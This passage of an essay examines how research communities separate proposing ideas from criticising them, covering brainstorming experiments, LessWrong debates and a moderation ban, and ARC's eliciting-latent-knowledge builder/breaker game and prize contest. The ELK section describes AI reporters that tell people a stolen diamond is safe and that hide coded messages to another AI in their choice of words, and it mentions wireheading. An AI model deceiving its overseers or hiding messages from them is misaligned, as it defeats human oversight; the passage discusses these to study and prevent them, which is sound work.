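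Girotra and colleagues, who proposed judging a process by its best idea, compared groups that worked together throughout with hybrid groups, whose members worked alone first and then met. Diehl and Stroebe had recommended the hybrid approach in 1987, with individuals generating ideas and groups evaluating them. The hybrid groups had more ideas and better ones, and were slightly better at recognising their best. Their rankings agreed very weakly with those of independent judges, and the other groups' rankings did not agree at all.

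Girotra and colleagues also tested Osborn's advice to build on other people's ideas. Groups that did this more produced no more ideas, and the ideas that built on earlier ones were no better. This is one more reason to think that meetings help people judge ideas rather than generate them. The experiment is evidence about how to arrange a process, but because neither kind of group faced harsh criticism, it is only indirect evidence about whether criticism suppresses ideas.

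### Twenty minutes and several years

Nearly all the experiments lasted less than an hour. That is long enough to see whether people hold ideas back when they expect to be judged, but too short to see whether strict rejection leaves them with too little to learn from, because nobody has enough proposals judged. It is also too short to see authors grow tired and leave, or become cautious as their reputation grows, as in Demski's story about his Twitter accounts. Diehl and Stroebe's students would never meet the judges again, but a researcher who publishes a bad proposal will meet its readers at conferences and perhaps in a job interview, so the fear could be greater than in the laboratory. It could also be weaker, because experienced researchers are used to criticism.

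Most participants were students, and many samples were small. The 48 schoolboys made up only three groups of four in each condition. The main exceptions are the 3M scientists, whose experiment didn't involve criticism, and the healthcare and planning groups, whose members had a stake in the result. Alignment researchers mostly receive criticism from experts who have found a fatal flaw in a technical argument, and none of the controlled experiments included critics of that kind.

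The problems also differed from research problems. Anyone can suggest a way to reduce traffic, and an experimenter can count the suggestions without checking whether they would work. Osborn said that the problem for a brainstorm should be specific enough for everyone to aim at a single target. A proposal for controlling an advanced AI system may take months to state clearly, and a researcher may have two or three to offer in a year. A drop from 46 suggestions to 26 with a judge behind a mirror is weak evidence about whether that researcher would write the third proposal.

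The difference in effort could change which explanation matters most. Diehl and Stroebe argued that free riding was a minor cause in their experiments, partly because suggesting an idea takes almost no effort, whereas people slack much more in strenuous tasks such as pulling a rope. Writing a research proposal is strenuous, and everyone in the field benefits if somebody does it. Researchers could therefore leave the proposing to others and spend their time on objections, which are usually quicker to write, even if they aren't afraid of being judged.

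## The argument over whether LessWrong criticises too much or too little

Many LessWrong members have read and criticised one another for more than ten years, whereas laboratory groups brainstorm for twenty minutes and disband. For much of that time, members have argued about whether the criticism does harm. Some say it drives writers away, while others say readers accept ideas too easily. Nearly all the evidence is testimony, though there are a few counts.

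### Training only Prune

Alkjash wrote in 2018 that rationalist training "slants towards developing Prune over Babble". Some of his readers said the same of LessWrong itself, and one worried especially about babble among several people. Babbling together is harder because anyone can practise having ideas alone, but a half-formed idea on a forum needs someone else to take it up.

One commenter offered rationalist training in Berkeley, California, as a counterexample. That may show that rationalists can teach people to produce ideas, but it is weak evidence about the forum, because someone could leave a workshop with many ideas and still not dare to post them.

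### Seven babble challenges

Between 1 October and 12 November 2020, a user called Jacob tried to supply the missing training by posting seven weekly "babble challenges", which were meant to exercise Babble separately from Prune. Each set a problem, such as sending something to the moon, and usually asked for 50 answers, so participants had to keep going after they ran out of obvious ones.

The first challenge received 114 comments and the last received 31. A member who chose the final post for promotion on the site reported using the technique several times since the series began. This member thought the challenges had given many users a good reason to write their first comments and made LessWrong feel more like a place where people practise something together.

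Another participant gave a more detailed account of a session with Eli Tyre, a fellow user, who had asked for ideas about "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds. The participant produced 74 topics in the first half hour and credited the challenges for how easily they came. But the topics answered a slightly different question from the one Tyre had in mind, so the two had to go back and prune. The participant realised afterwards that Tyre had been trying to steer the session, but had perhaps held back in case it was best to keep babble and prune strictly separate. A question from Tyre in the first ten minutes might have saved much of the pruning, at the risk of interrupting the flow.

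None of this shows that the challenges made anyone think better. Nobody compared the participants with similar people who hadn't taken part, or tested them before and after on a different kind of problem. A person who reaches 50 answers more easily in week seven may have more ideas, or may just have learned to accept worse ones. The comment counts are only a rough measure of interest, since one person can write several comments and the people who found the exercise useless had probably stopped coming by November. The task also removed the criticism that supposedly keeps people quiet, so someone who happily lists 50 ways to reach the moon may still not post a theory that strangers will criticise.

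### Ngo's opposite complaint

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made nearly the opposite complaint in the same year. He said LessWrong's epistemic standards, meaning what its members require before they believe something, were too low for the site to make progress. He later called that wording too strong and said instead that the standards were low enough to be an important bottleneck.

To make his case, Ngo sorted the top posts from the 2018 review that were not about AI, plus some that another user had offered as good examples. He classed many of them, including *Babble*, as interesting speculations about psychology and society that he had no way of checking, and several others as introductions to basic material from other fields. He noted that Yudkowsky's original essays had drawn on the best academic knowledge, whereas most of these posts did not. He wanted people to treat such ideas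 as hypotheses, investigate them, and combine the related ones into a single framework.

A member who had joined in 2012 largely agreed, and used alkjash's sequence as the example. The member wrote that babble and prune felt right, but that it would have been good if someone had searched the scientific literature to see whether it held up, or run an experiment. When alkjash wrote, there was already plenty to find, including Campbell's theory, which was 58 years old, and Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, which were 31.

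Raymond Arnold, one of the site's moderators, thought LessWrong should move in Ngo's direction. He said it had been essential to establish better ways to babble, but the site was now doing well enough at that to set clearer expectations about pruning. Ngo replied that he didn't like babble and prune as a model of intellectual development. He proposed five steps instead:

1. Babble.
2. Prune.
3. Extensive scholarship.
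4. More pruning.
5. Distilling the scholarship into common knowledge.

Ngo said his main criticism of LessWrong was its lack of scholarship and distillation, not its lack of pruning. He thought each step was harder than the one before, so people who concentrate on babble and prune miss almost all the work. Arnold basically agreed, and said he had meant "babble and prune" only as rough shorthand. He would add original research and more rigorous theorising to the third step. He saw the site's annual review as a stronger version of the second step, and also a little of the fifth because some authors rewrote their posts more clearly for it.

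Arnold had also tried to take one idea as far as the third step. Yudkowsky had suggested that mathematicians are unusually law-abiding, and Arnold asked on the site how anyone might check. He got little serious response, probably because checking was much harder than having the idea, and he came to doubt the question was worth the effort. Another reader quoted the writer Venkatesh Rao on why independent researchers so often stop at this point. Rao put the ratio of unseen to visible work at more than ten to one for research and at most three to one for a blog post, which people can manage in their spare time.

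Another reply defended the imbalance on the grounds that when hypotheses are easy to generate and hard to test, it makes sense to collect many before choosing one to test. By the best-of-n formula, this works only if people can choose with some accuracy. Ngo's complaint was partly that readers treated ideas that felt convincing as established, and how convincing an idea feels may be a poor guide to whether it deserves a year's work.

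A moderator objected to the phrase "low epistemic standards". He thought LessWrong judged evidence better than most communities but that its members rarely worked together or in depth, and guessed that better collaboration could make progress 10 to 100 times faster. Ngo answered that the lack of depth came from low standards, because people who accept an idea before anyone has explored it have little reason to explore it.

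One reader warned that pressing people to do deeper work would fail on a forum, where nobody's career depends on it. The reader thought people on the old LessWrong had felt too browbeaten to post much, and suggested that members hold ideas more loosely but offer authors a clear way to win wider acceptance for them. Ngo thought they agreed on the solution. He said he was criticising people who changed their beliefs too much after reading short, speculative posts, not the people who wrote them.

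### Losing writers to nitpicking

In 2023 an anonymous user warned on the EA Forum that both it and LessWrong were losing good writers to nitpicking. The user had belonged to the EA Forum for more than seven years and had mostly stopped posting on either site for that reason. Most of the post reproduced a LessWrong essay by Duncan Sabien, who compared some commenters to Socrates. In Sabien's view, Socrates could win any argument because he only asked questions, never had a position to defend, and left others to do all the explaining. Sabien thought a community needs one or two such people to expose false claims, but that if many members imitate them, the people who build things will stop or go elsewhere.

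Sabien borrowed much of this from Vaniver, who sits on the board of the organisation that runs LessWrong. Some years earlier, when little new material was appearing on the site, commenters had proposed being even harsher to authors so that they would produce better work. Vaniver asked authors what would get them to write more, and they said harsh comments were a large drawback to posting. This is better evidence than a commenter's impression of the site, because he asked the people who had stopped. But he gave no numbers, and authors may find it easier to blame their critics than to admit they had run out of things to say.

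A commenter on the EA Forum post asked whether a community should keep falsehoods out from the start or "prune them later at leisure". In the commenter's example, a person starts from rough premises, such as that adults are smarter than children, and someone interrupts to say that some children are smarter than many adults. The interruption is correct, but it derails a train of thought that might have led to something useful. If writers come to expect such interruptions, they close the draft and do something else.

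Screening ideas early saves time when the argument depends on the rough premise. If the conclusion holds only when every adult is smarter than every child, for example, interrupting to object spares everyone the rest. But a critic often can't tell whether the argument depends on the premise until the author has finished.

Another commenter posted only when the wish to post outweighed the fear of criticism, which sometimes happened only with very emotional subjects. The commenter took the large number of comments on articles about scandals as evidence that this was common. If that is right, a harsh forum may get plenty of posts and still lose the quiet, tentative ones. The commenter also found it daunting that professionals with doctorates had written so many of the featured posts. This is close to Demski's account of the old LessWrong, where good work raised the standard without anyone being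 harsh. The anonymous poster guessed, without data, that for every well-known writer who leaves because of nitpicking, tens to more than a hundred others leave silently.

### A three-year ban

In August 2025, LessWrong's head moderator, Oliver Habryka, banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had written more than 4,500 comments on the site, many of which asked an author for a definition or an example. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka wrote that he had spent about 100 hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

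When Habryka asked people about LessWrong's culture, more than half the time he heard one of two descriptions. Some people valued it as a place that forces you to get your arguments together. Others found posting unrewarding, because commenters would tear apart some minor point and imply that the author was stupid. Habryka thought both were right, and often found that a comment by Achmiz had contributed to one impression or the other. He feared that LessWrong could drift towards sneering, where people tear things down without saying exactly what is wrong. He also saw the opposite danger, which he named after LinkedIn, where members protect one another's reputations and nobody says anything critical.

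His main argument was that critical comments take less effort to write than to answer. He guessed that an acceptable reply takes about five times as long. If each question takes four minutes to write, ten questions take the critic 40 minutes and the author more than three hours. In a university seminar, people who keep asking easily answered questions lose standing, and somebody asks them to stop. On a forum, readers come and go, so few of them notice the pattern, and an author who doesn't answer seems to have no answer. A question can still be worth asking despite this ratio, since a 20-minute reply might save 100 readers a minute of confusion each.

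When the new version of LessWrong was just starting, the moderator Ben Pace explained the problem to Achmiz in terms much like alkjash's. In an early warning, he wrote that the site needed both a great generative process and a great evaluative one, and predicted that low-effort criticism would "destroy the first stage before we get the second". Arnold (2023) ruled on a quarrel between Achmiz and Sabien in *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*. By then he was less worried that annoying commenters would kill the site, because enough people were posting. LessWrong had grown out of its most fragile period with Achmiz still commenting, so Pace's prediction had not come true, though the site might have grown faster without him.

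Habryka also argued that veiled aggression deserves a heavier penalty than open aggression because it is harder to catch. If moderators catch one offence in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the offender's gain to deter it. But when aggression is hard to identify, moderators can also easily see it where there is none. An honest questioner who fears a heavy penalty for seeming to sneer may stop asking, so the suppression claim applies to critics as well as authors.

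Achmiz replied that he and the moderators disagreed about how to run a forum, and that Habryka had presented their disagreement as Achmiz's failure to learn. He rejected the comparison with a seminar because it assumed that authors could easily answer his questions. He invited readers to look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often anyone had readily supplied them. If authors usually couldn't, the questions had exposed real gaps. He also suggested gentler remedies, including a way for users to ignore one another and separate sections with different degrees of rigour, like those of the old site.

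In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Zack M. Davis (2026) defended Achmiz at length. He argued that the two descriptions of LessWrong go together, because a forum can force authors to improve their arguments only if commenters point out errors, including minor ones. He also noted that Habryka had objected to Achmiz calling authors' answers insufficient, but had not asked whether they were. Habryka's case was about Achmiz's strictness and manner, while Davis was asking whether his criticism was accurate. As an example from his own work, Davis described emailing Achmiz for help with a passage that readers had misunderstood. Achmiz kept objecting until Davis cut an analogy he was fond of, which made the passage less engaging but clearer. Davis had asked for this criticism and received it in private, so most of the reasons authors give for dreading criticism did not apply.

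Davis and Vaniver also disagreed about whether authors can learn to take criticism. Vaniver had come to think of his own tolerance for it as an incidental fact about himself, like his height. Davis thought it was more like strength, which people can train. Even if Davis is right, a newcomer who leaves after the first few comments doesn't get that training. Other members also objected to the ban, and one reader of *Banning Said Achmiz* called it "a critical step backwards for this site".

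### Who stayed away

Habryka wrote in a footnote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. This is the claim that criticism suppresses posting, made about one critic, so others could check it by asking the authors. Achmiz said that earlier claims of this kind had turned out to be doubtful. Davis collected the authors' own statements, and Benjamin Hoffman wrote about his own case in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025).

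| Author | Stated view of Achmiz |
|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Withheld an essay from LessWrong because of him |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Felt an unpleasant sneer on posts, and thanked the moderators for the ban |
| DirectedEvolution | Named him among three people who made the site worse, but opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort |
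| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions off-putting in 2023, but a year later had liked several of his comments |
| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion and remembered no personal experience of him |
| Jacob Falkovich | Disliked his manner until he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose |
| Benjamin Hoffman | Denied that their conflict was a major reason he had left |

Only Sabien clearly kept work off the site because of Achmiz. Habryka had earlier listed Alexander and Falkovich among the writers Achmiz discouraged, and Davis concluded that Habryka's reports of private complaints were unreliable. Habryka answered that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019. Alexander didn't remember this, but said he basically trusted Habryka. In the exchange with Achmiz, Habryka also quoted Arnold's recollection from 2023 of seven complaints from users with at least 2,000 karma (points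 from other members' votes). One of the seven had named Achmiz as the reason for leaving, and three or four others had cited him as an example of something that made them take part less. Nobody outside the moderation team can check these complaints.

Falkovich's change of mind resembles the result of Curhan's bargaining experiment, in which the same remark helped or hurt depending on the motive people saw behind it. Falkovich had taken Achmiz's comments as a sign of dislike, and once he knew that Achmiz didn't mean them that way, he welcomed them.

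Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even if no authors had complained, because he had seen the effects of Achmiz's comments himself. Davis replied that if the comments threatened the site, one would expect authors to complain, so their complaints or silence must count as evidence. Davis is right that both count, but silence is weak evidence because people who leave quietly don't explain why.

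Counts of posts would be more informative. LessWrong lets established authors ban users from commenting on their posts, and eight authors had banned Achmiz. If his comments had been holding them back, they should have posted more after banning him than similar authors who hadn't. Researchers could also compare how many people published a first post, and how many went on to a second, before and after August 2025. Other changes to the site would affect this second comparison, and the first has the problem that authors may ban a critic when they are about to write more anyway. Neither side based its case on such counts.

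By Habryka's figures, four earlier threads about Achmiz's conduct totalled about 192,000 words. Some of the site's most committed members spent that effort arguing about how to discuss ideas. Achmiz said that the moderators had started most of the long threads and kept them going.

### Different stages, shared work

Ngo and the writers who left can both be right. Commenters can object to many of a post's details while the community adopts its terms without anyone testing its main claim. This is roughly what happened to *Babble*, which commenters disputed in detail and users later voted among the best posts of 2018.

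Suppose 100 members each have an idea worth writing up, but 60 don't post because they expect harsh comments. Readers come to believe 30 of the 40 ideas that appear, and somebody properly checks two of those 30. Criticism has kept 60 ideas off the forum, and readers still believe 28 that nobody has checked. If the comments became gentler and nothing else changed, all 100 ideas would appear and readers would believe 75 of them, including 73 that nobody had checked. Harsher comments would reduce the number of unchecked beliefs, but only by keeping more ideas off the forum. To fix both problems, readers would have to believe less on first reading, or more people would have to check ideas.

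The two complaints do conflict over who should do that work. Scholarship begins with definitions, examples and evidence, which are what Achmiz asked for. Demanding them from the author on the day of publication screens ideas early, but it puts a much heavier burden on the author than if another reader looked for them. Few readers volunteer, for the reason Rao gave, so the first day's comments may be the only test most posts get. On a site like that, going easier on authors gives up some real checking, even if many of the comments miss the point.

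The annual review delays some of the criticism, much as Osborn wanted groups to wait until the next day. In the first review, a user called Bucky checked a scientific paper that another member's post had relied on, and argued that it didn't support the post's conclusions. A moderator said this had changed his verdict on the post from true to false. The post had been on the site for many months by then, so the criticism came too late to stop its author from publishing it or to stop earlier readers from believing it.

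## How alignment researchers have tried to separate proposing from criticising

Unlike LessWrong's annual review, which postpones criticism, an older norm in the same community postpones proposals. In 2007, Yudkowsky urged readers of Overcoming Bias to hold off on proposing solutions, a rule of the psychologist Norman Maier's that he took from a textbook by Robyn Dawes. Maier had noticed that people who face a problem together start suggesting answers at once. The discussion then turns to the merits of those answers, members grow attached to their own, and better ones never come up. He therefore told groups to discuss the problem as thoroughly as possible before suggesting solutions.

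Yudkowsky thought settling on an answer too quickly did the most damage on the hardest problems, such as AI. He complained that most people he met decided how to make an AI good for the world within seconds of hearing the question.

Alkjash's advice, eleven years later, is nearly the reverse, because he was writing for a silent reader who finds it too hard to produce an answer, while Maier's groups found it too easy. In *Babble*, a bad idea does little harm, since Prune can throw it away. Maier thought that people want an idea to win once they have voiced it, which makes it hard for the group to throw away. If he was right, someone other than the person who proposed the idea should do the pruning.

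To follow a rule against early proposals, people need to know when they have discussed the problem for long enough, but alignment researchers don't agree on what the problem is. Some have made clarifying it a research programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, called this work "deconfusion" in 2018. The LessWrong topic page *Deconfusion* quotes MIRI's definition, which is roughly being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

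### Builder and breaker

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, instead proposed solutions constantly. Working alone, he alternated between thinking of a training method that might keep an AI honest and a plausible story in which the method fails. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* as a game between a "builder", who proposes a method, and a "breaker", who looks for a case that defeats it. The division of labour is similar to alkjash's babble and prune, though they did not borrow those terms.

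Their problem concerns an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People watch the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos they like. But a thief could remove the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and that video would look fine. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the thief would tamper with the camera. This is its latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using what the predictor has worked out.

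The builder first proposes the obvious method, training the reporter on easy cases in the hope that it stays honest on hard ones. For example, a weak AI could run the vault and tamper with the camera only in ways that anyone would notice, so people would know the right answers and could reward the reporter for giving them.

The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and the human observer each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the influences between them, but their diagrams differ. The builder has to say which reporter the training should produce in this case, and wants a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's variables into the human's, so that facts about what occupies each point in space become an answer about where the diamond is. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead, a "human simulator", which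 works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The person is right in every training example, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. When a stronger AI hides a theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

The builder can still argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent, or that training would produce the right reporter after all, but can't dismiss the scenario just for being unlikely. Christiano and colleagues agreed that a real AI would reason much more messily than a Bayes net, but they held that the method must still work if the predictor happens to reason like one. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong and that it knows better, so borderline cases don't count.

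In the revised proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then supplies the training answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a human could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training and is penalised. This would happen often, because an observer who checks three weaknesses at random would check the exploited one only 3 per cent of the time.

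The breaker answers with a better simulator, one that imitates a tireless human who checks all 100 weaknesses. In training, it makes mistakes only where the predictor is also fooled, and the direct translator would make the same mistakes. But the simulator will miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder next suggests having AI assistants teach people the missing science, but the breaker points out that this could take far more computing than training the predictor did. The builder then suggests searching directly for the concepts that would let people predict best, and the breaker objects that those concepts might not include anything like a diamond.

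In alkjash's model, a filter chooses from a pool of candidates. Here there is usually one proposal at a time, and each objection determines what the next proposal has to address. This is closer to Wentworth's mathematician, who learns from counterexamples where a proof might lie, and to Gabora's thinker honing a single idea. The builder also learns much more from each rejection than from a bare yes or no. The rules require someone to make the next proposal, whereas a forum discussion can end with the objection because nobody has to make another proposal.

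The breaker is about as strict as a critic can be, because one possible failure is enough to reject a method. Whether those rejections are right depends on what the method is for. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They therefore wanted a method that works however capable the AI becomes, and for that purpose a far-fetched counterexample is a good reason to reject. For a company that wants next year's model to be a bit more honest, many of the same rejections would be wrong. The strictness also makes the work quick, because two people can play several rounds on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

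### Paying people to build

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The rules, set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, required each entry to address every counterexample published so far. If several people sent in a similar idea, the organisers could post it with a new counterexample, which later entries also had to address. Later entrants therefore had more objections to overcome, but could read them all before starting.

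By 14 January, the organisers had 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and they awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Most entries came later. The final figures below are from Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, except the amount for full prizes and the number of entries without an award, which were calculated by subtraction.

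| Outcome | Proposals | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of $5,000 to $20,000 | 32 | $250,000 |
| Honourable mention of $1,000 | 24 | $24,000 |
| No award | 141 | none |
| Total | 197 | $274,000 |

The organisers gave prizes to entries that got past the counterexamples already on the list, then published a new counterexample to each winning strategy, so a prize didn't mean that a proposal had worked.

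The most popular winning strategy was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. The obvious counterexample is that the reporter could encode information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC thought this would nearly always be possible, so entries that failed in this way got at most an honourable mention. Other entries blocked the code by allowing only a few possible answers to each question, or by requiring all the answers to be consistent. To defeat these entries, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in answers to questions that the observations don't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded them prizes. The prizes, worth thousands of dollars, therefore depended on how much the breaker had to assume to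 defeat a proposal.

This reverses the incentives described in the complaint about alignment research, and 197 entries in about two months is a lot for a technical problem. It's unclear from the contest which part of the arrangement produced them, because ARC combined money, a clear problem, published objections and a promise that someone would read each entry, and there was no comparison contest without the money.

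The entries were also less varied than their number suggests. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the organisers admitted underestimating how much the proposals would converge. When they listed the winners by strategy, 16 of the 29 listings were for helping a second AI. Nobody measured how strongly the entries' qualities were correlated, but if the correlation between any two were 0.5, the best of 197 would be expected to be only about as good as the best of 24 independent ideas. The list of counterexamples may have caused some of the convergence, since everyone was trying to get round the same obstacles. There may also be few sensible approaches to the problem.

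The organisers warned that they made many fuzzy judgement calls, that their standards shifted between the two halves of the contest, and that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. One entrant argued in the comments that the published counterexample didn't apply to one of their proposals. An organiser first replied that the proposal belonged under a different strategy, then conceded that he might have misunderstood it and asked for a more precise description. Entrants who didn't follow the thread, or didn't care to argue, would not have had their proposals reconsidered in this way.

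In the same thread on Alignment Research Center's results, Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, estimated the chance of a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps one in three. He thought that after about nine months they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found no fundamental obstacle. Another commenter thought it was a mistake to require a worst-case solution. The same training data will fit many different models, so a method has to assume something about the structure of the model to pick out the honest one, and no such assumption holds for every model. On this view, the rules excluded the most promising proposals, and the contest couldn't reveal this because those proposals would have been judged failures or never submitted.

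### A cooperative game

Demski won one of the prizes for proposing to test reporters by changing the predictor's internal state and checking whether the reporter's other answers changed sensibly. In September of that year, *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) extended the method beyond ARC's problem. Demski had written about babble and prune two years earlier, but he didn't use those terms in this paper. He called builder/breaker more or less the ordinary method of philosophy, and thought it helped to have it written down.

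Demski treated the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that would really prevent a catastrophe. The breaker guards against accepting a bad plan, and the builder guards against rejecting a good one.

In this version, a breaker should look for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski took it as a good sign if the breaker could offer only a minor technical objection, because a breaker who thought the whole plan hopeless should have produced something broader. Authors on LessWrong had been reading such objections as insults. An agreed rule about what small objections mean could make them easier to bear, just as criticism was easier to bear from an ally in Curhan's experiment. The rule works only if the breaker looked for a larger flaw first, and Demski allowed that a breaker may sometimes have a vague sense of doom and be able to point only to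 details.

He also described an early stage, when plans and objections are both informal, and a late stage, when both are exact. This protects rough ideas from precise criticism, which was Van Nostrand's worry about butterfly ideas, while still allowing informal objections.

People outside the game can mistake a breaker's objection for a forecast. Alignment researchers often ask what would happen if an AI "wireheaded", meaning that it took control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Demski finds it understandable that someone who read a lot of this literature would conclude that researchers are confident it will happen. Their point is that rewards alone can't rule it out. If somebody proposed a plan that relied on AIs wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't. A newcomer who takes every objection as a forecast will think the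 field more pessimistic than it is, and may not propose anything.

ARC's breaker can use any counterexample, however improbable, but Demski thought the game could also handle plans that will only probably work. In that version, the builder responds to a counterexample by stating an assumption that makes it unlikely. The breaker can answer that one unlikely failure suggests many others, which together are too probable to dismiss. A plan that can fail in 30 independent ways, each with a 2 per cent chance, will fail about 45 per cent of the time.

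A commenter objected that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter's example was an AI that first learns by imitating people and then gets a reward for approaching a diamond. It might come to want diamonds or the reward itself. Which it wants depends on the details of the training, which researchers could study by experiment. But players of the game tend to conclude that the simple method is useless instead of asking when it would work.

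The reply was that a builder is free to make this argument. It compared the game to heuristic search, the family in which Wentworth had placed babble and prune, where a good searcher goes back to discarded options after getting stuck. On this view, players who treat counterexamples as conclusive are playing the game badly. That is a fair defence of the rules, but the bias may be hard to avoid in practice. A counterexample can take an afternoon to invent, while the experiment that answers it may take months, so the builder will often have moved to another proposal before there is any reason to return.

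MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, linked to Demski's essay in job advertisements in 2023 and 2024. A November 2025 post of advice for people working on the core problems of alignment also linked to it.

### Productive mistakes

In a comment on Demski's 2020 post, Adam Shimi quoted Shimura on Taniyama's good mistakes. Shimi used the same passage in a 2022 argument about alignment, when he worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He wrote that he wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thought the field was making progress because research advances more through "productive mistakes" than through correct answers. He gave examples from the history of science. Copernicus's model at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, and chemists worked out the basic molecular formulas by combining several approaches that each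 captured part of the truth.

Shimi recommended a habit that the investor Paul Graham had suggested for judging start-ups, which is to ask how a lame-looking idea could lead to something great before looking for its flaws. He then gave, for each of seven alignment research programmes, a doubt about it and something useful it had produced. For example, he disagreed with how ARC had stated its problem and with every solution it had proposed, but thought its report had started a lot of productive discussion. He still expected to criticise all seven programmes, but he wanted the criticism to find the part of an idea worth keeping. He didn't describe any of this in terms of babble and prune.

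He also argued for variety among researchers. Each way of looking at a problem yields less and less new evidence, so he thought it a mistake to ask which researcher you would want ten copies of. In terms of the best-of-n formula, ten different researchers produce less correlated ideas than ten copies of one.

A commenter who mostly agreed thought variety should come from many people thinking about the problem in a principled way. Researchers who aim at variety itself may end up with "wacky approaches that abandoned too much principled thinking too early", which the commenter admitted to having done. The commenter added that many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did many bad ones, and that it would help to know whether the great ones had any recognisable features at the time.

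The commenter also pointed out that histories of science count an idea as a success if it solved any important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. Suppose one odd idea in 100 eventually solves one of 50 important problems, each equally likely. Then only one in 5,000 solves the problem its author was working on. Researchers who aim at a problem will do better than chance, but they have to keep its constraints in mind while they generate ideas. This is the principled thinking that the commenter wanted to protect.

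In another exchange, a researcher told Shimi that he too liked productive mistakes, but found it hard to tell whether an author was claiming to have an insight that might solve alignment or only the best direction they could think of. He said newcomers put established researchers on a pedestal and waste months finding out which was meant. Shimi strongly agreed that authors should spell out their assumptions and insights. This is another argument for epistemic status labels, since they would help readers tell the two kinds of claim apart.

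### Refine

Shimi put his ideas into practice in 2022 with Refine, a three-month paid fellowship for people who wanted to start their own lines of conceptual research, which relies mainly on argument and mathematics. Existing programmes mostly attached newcomers to established researchers. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he wrote that people who start alone get hardly any feedback, because even established researchers get little on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for alignment research, and newcomers don't know anyone to ask. Without feedback, they find it hard to stay motivated or to know whether their work is relevant, so the field can lose people who would have proposed new ideas.

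Shimi reported the outcome in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. He had aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own ideas, though these weren't radically different from existing ones, and a third was still developing an agenda. A fourth had found an opportunity in field-building (helping the field to grow), and the fifth felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi counted none of the five as meeting his target, and planned no further cohorts.

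The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme. Several established researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the alignment problem deeply. He gave this praise extra weight because of what he called "the base negativity of the field". The phrase comes from a footnote and reflects one person's experience, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and his view is consistent with the complaint about alignment culture.

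Shimi blamed the failure partly on recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and in their chat groups, which attracted people who were alike in many ways and gave him no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have begun with exercises, a tour of existing research and "an early focus on poking as many holes as possible in models of alignment". He expected that mentors could then have helped much more, because they would have spent less effort translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to the problem.

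So Shimi, who had tried hardest to get stranger proposals out of newcomers, came to think that they needed more criticism at the start. His evidence is thin. He had five participants and no comparison group, some of the five already worked in alignment, and he judged the results himself within weeks of the end, though a new research agenda may well take longer than that to appear. He had also stopped believing in the goal of training people to find new directions, since it leaves the question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. But if he was right that criticism should come earlier, that favours Maier's rule and Wentworth's study of the maze over alkjash's advice, at least for people who don't yet know what a solution would have to achieve.

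### Two modes of conversation

Alek Westover, who has written about AI safety on his personal blog, suggested that people propose and criticise ideas at different times, by holding discussions in two explicit modes. He had noticed that people thinking about AI safety easily come to believe that alignment will happen by default, that nobody can affect the outcome, or that the problem is impossible. Pessimism about alignment can be self-fulfilling, but he also didn't want people to persuade themselves that all was well.

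In "butterfly mode", people put forward very rough ideas and only add to them. Nobody may call an idea inefficient or say that the government would never do it. Once they have a number of ideas, they say aloud that they are switching to "pruning mode", where they look for problems. In the next round of butterfly mode, they add assumptions or change the ideas to deal with the counterexamples they found. Westover took the word "butterfly" from Van Nostrand's essay, which he half remembered, and used "pruning" but not "babble".

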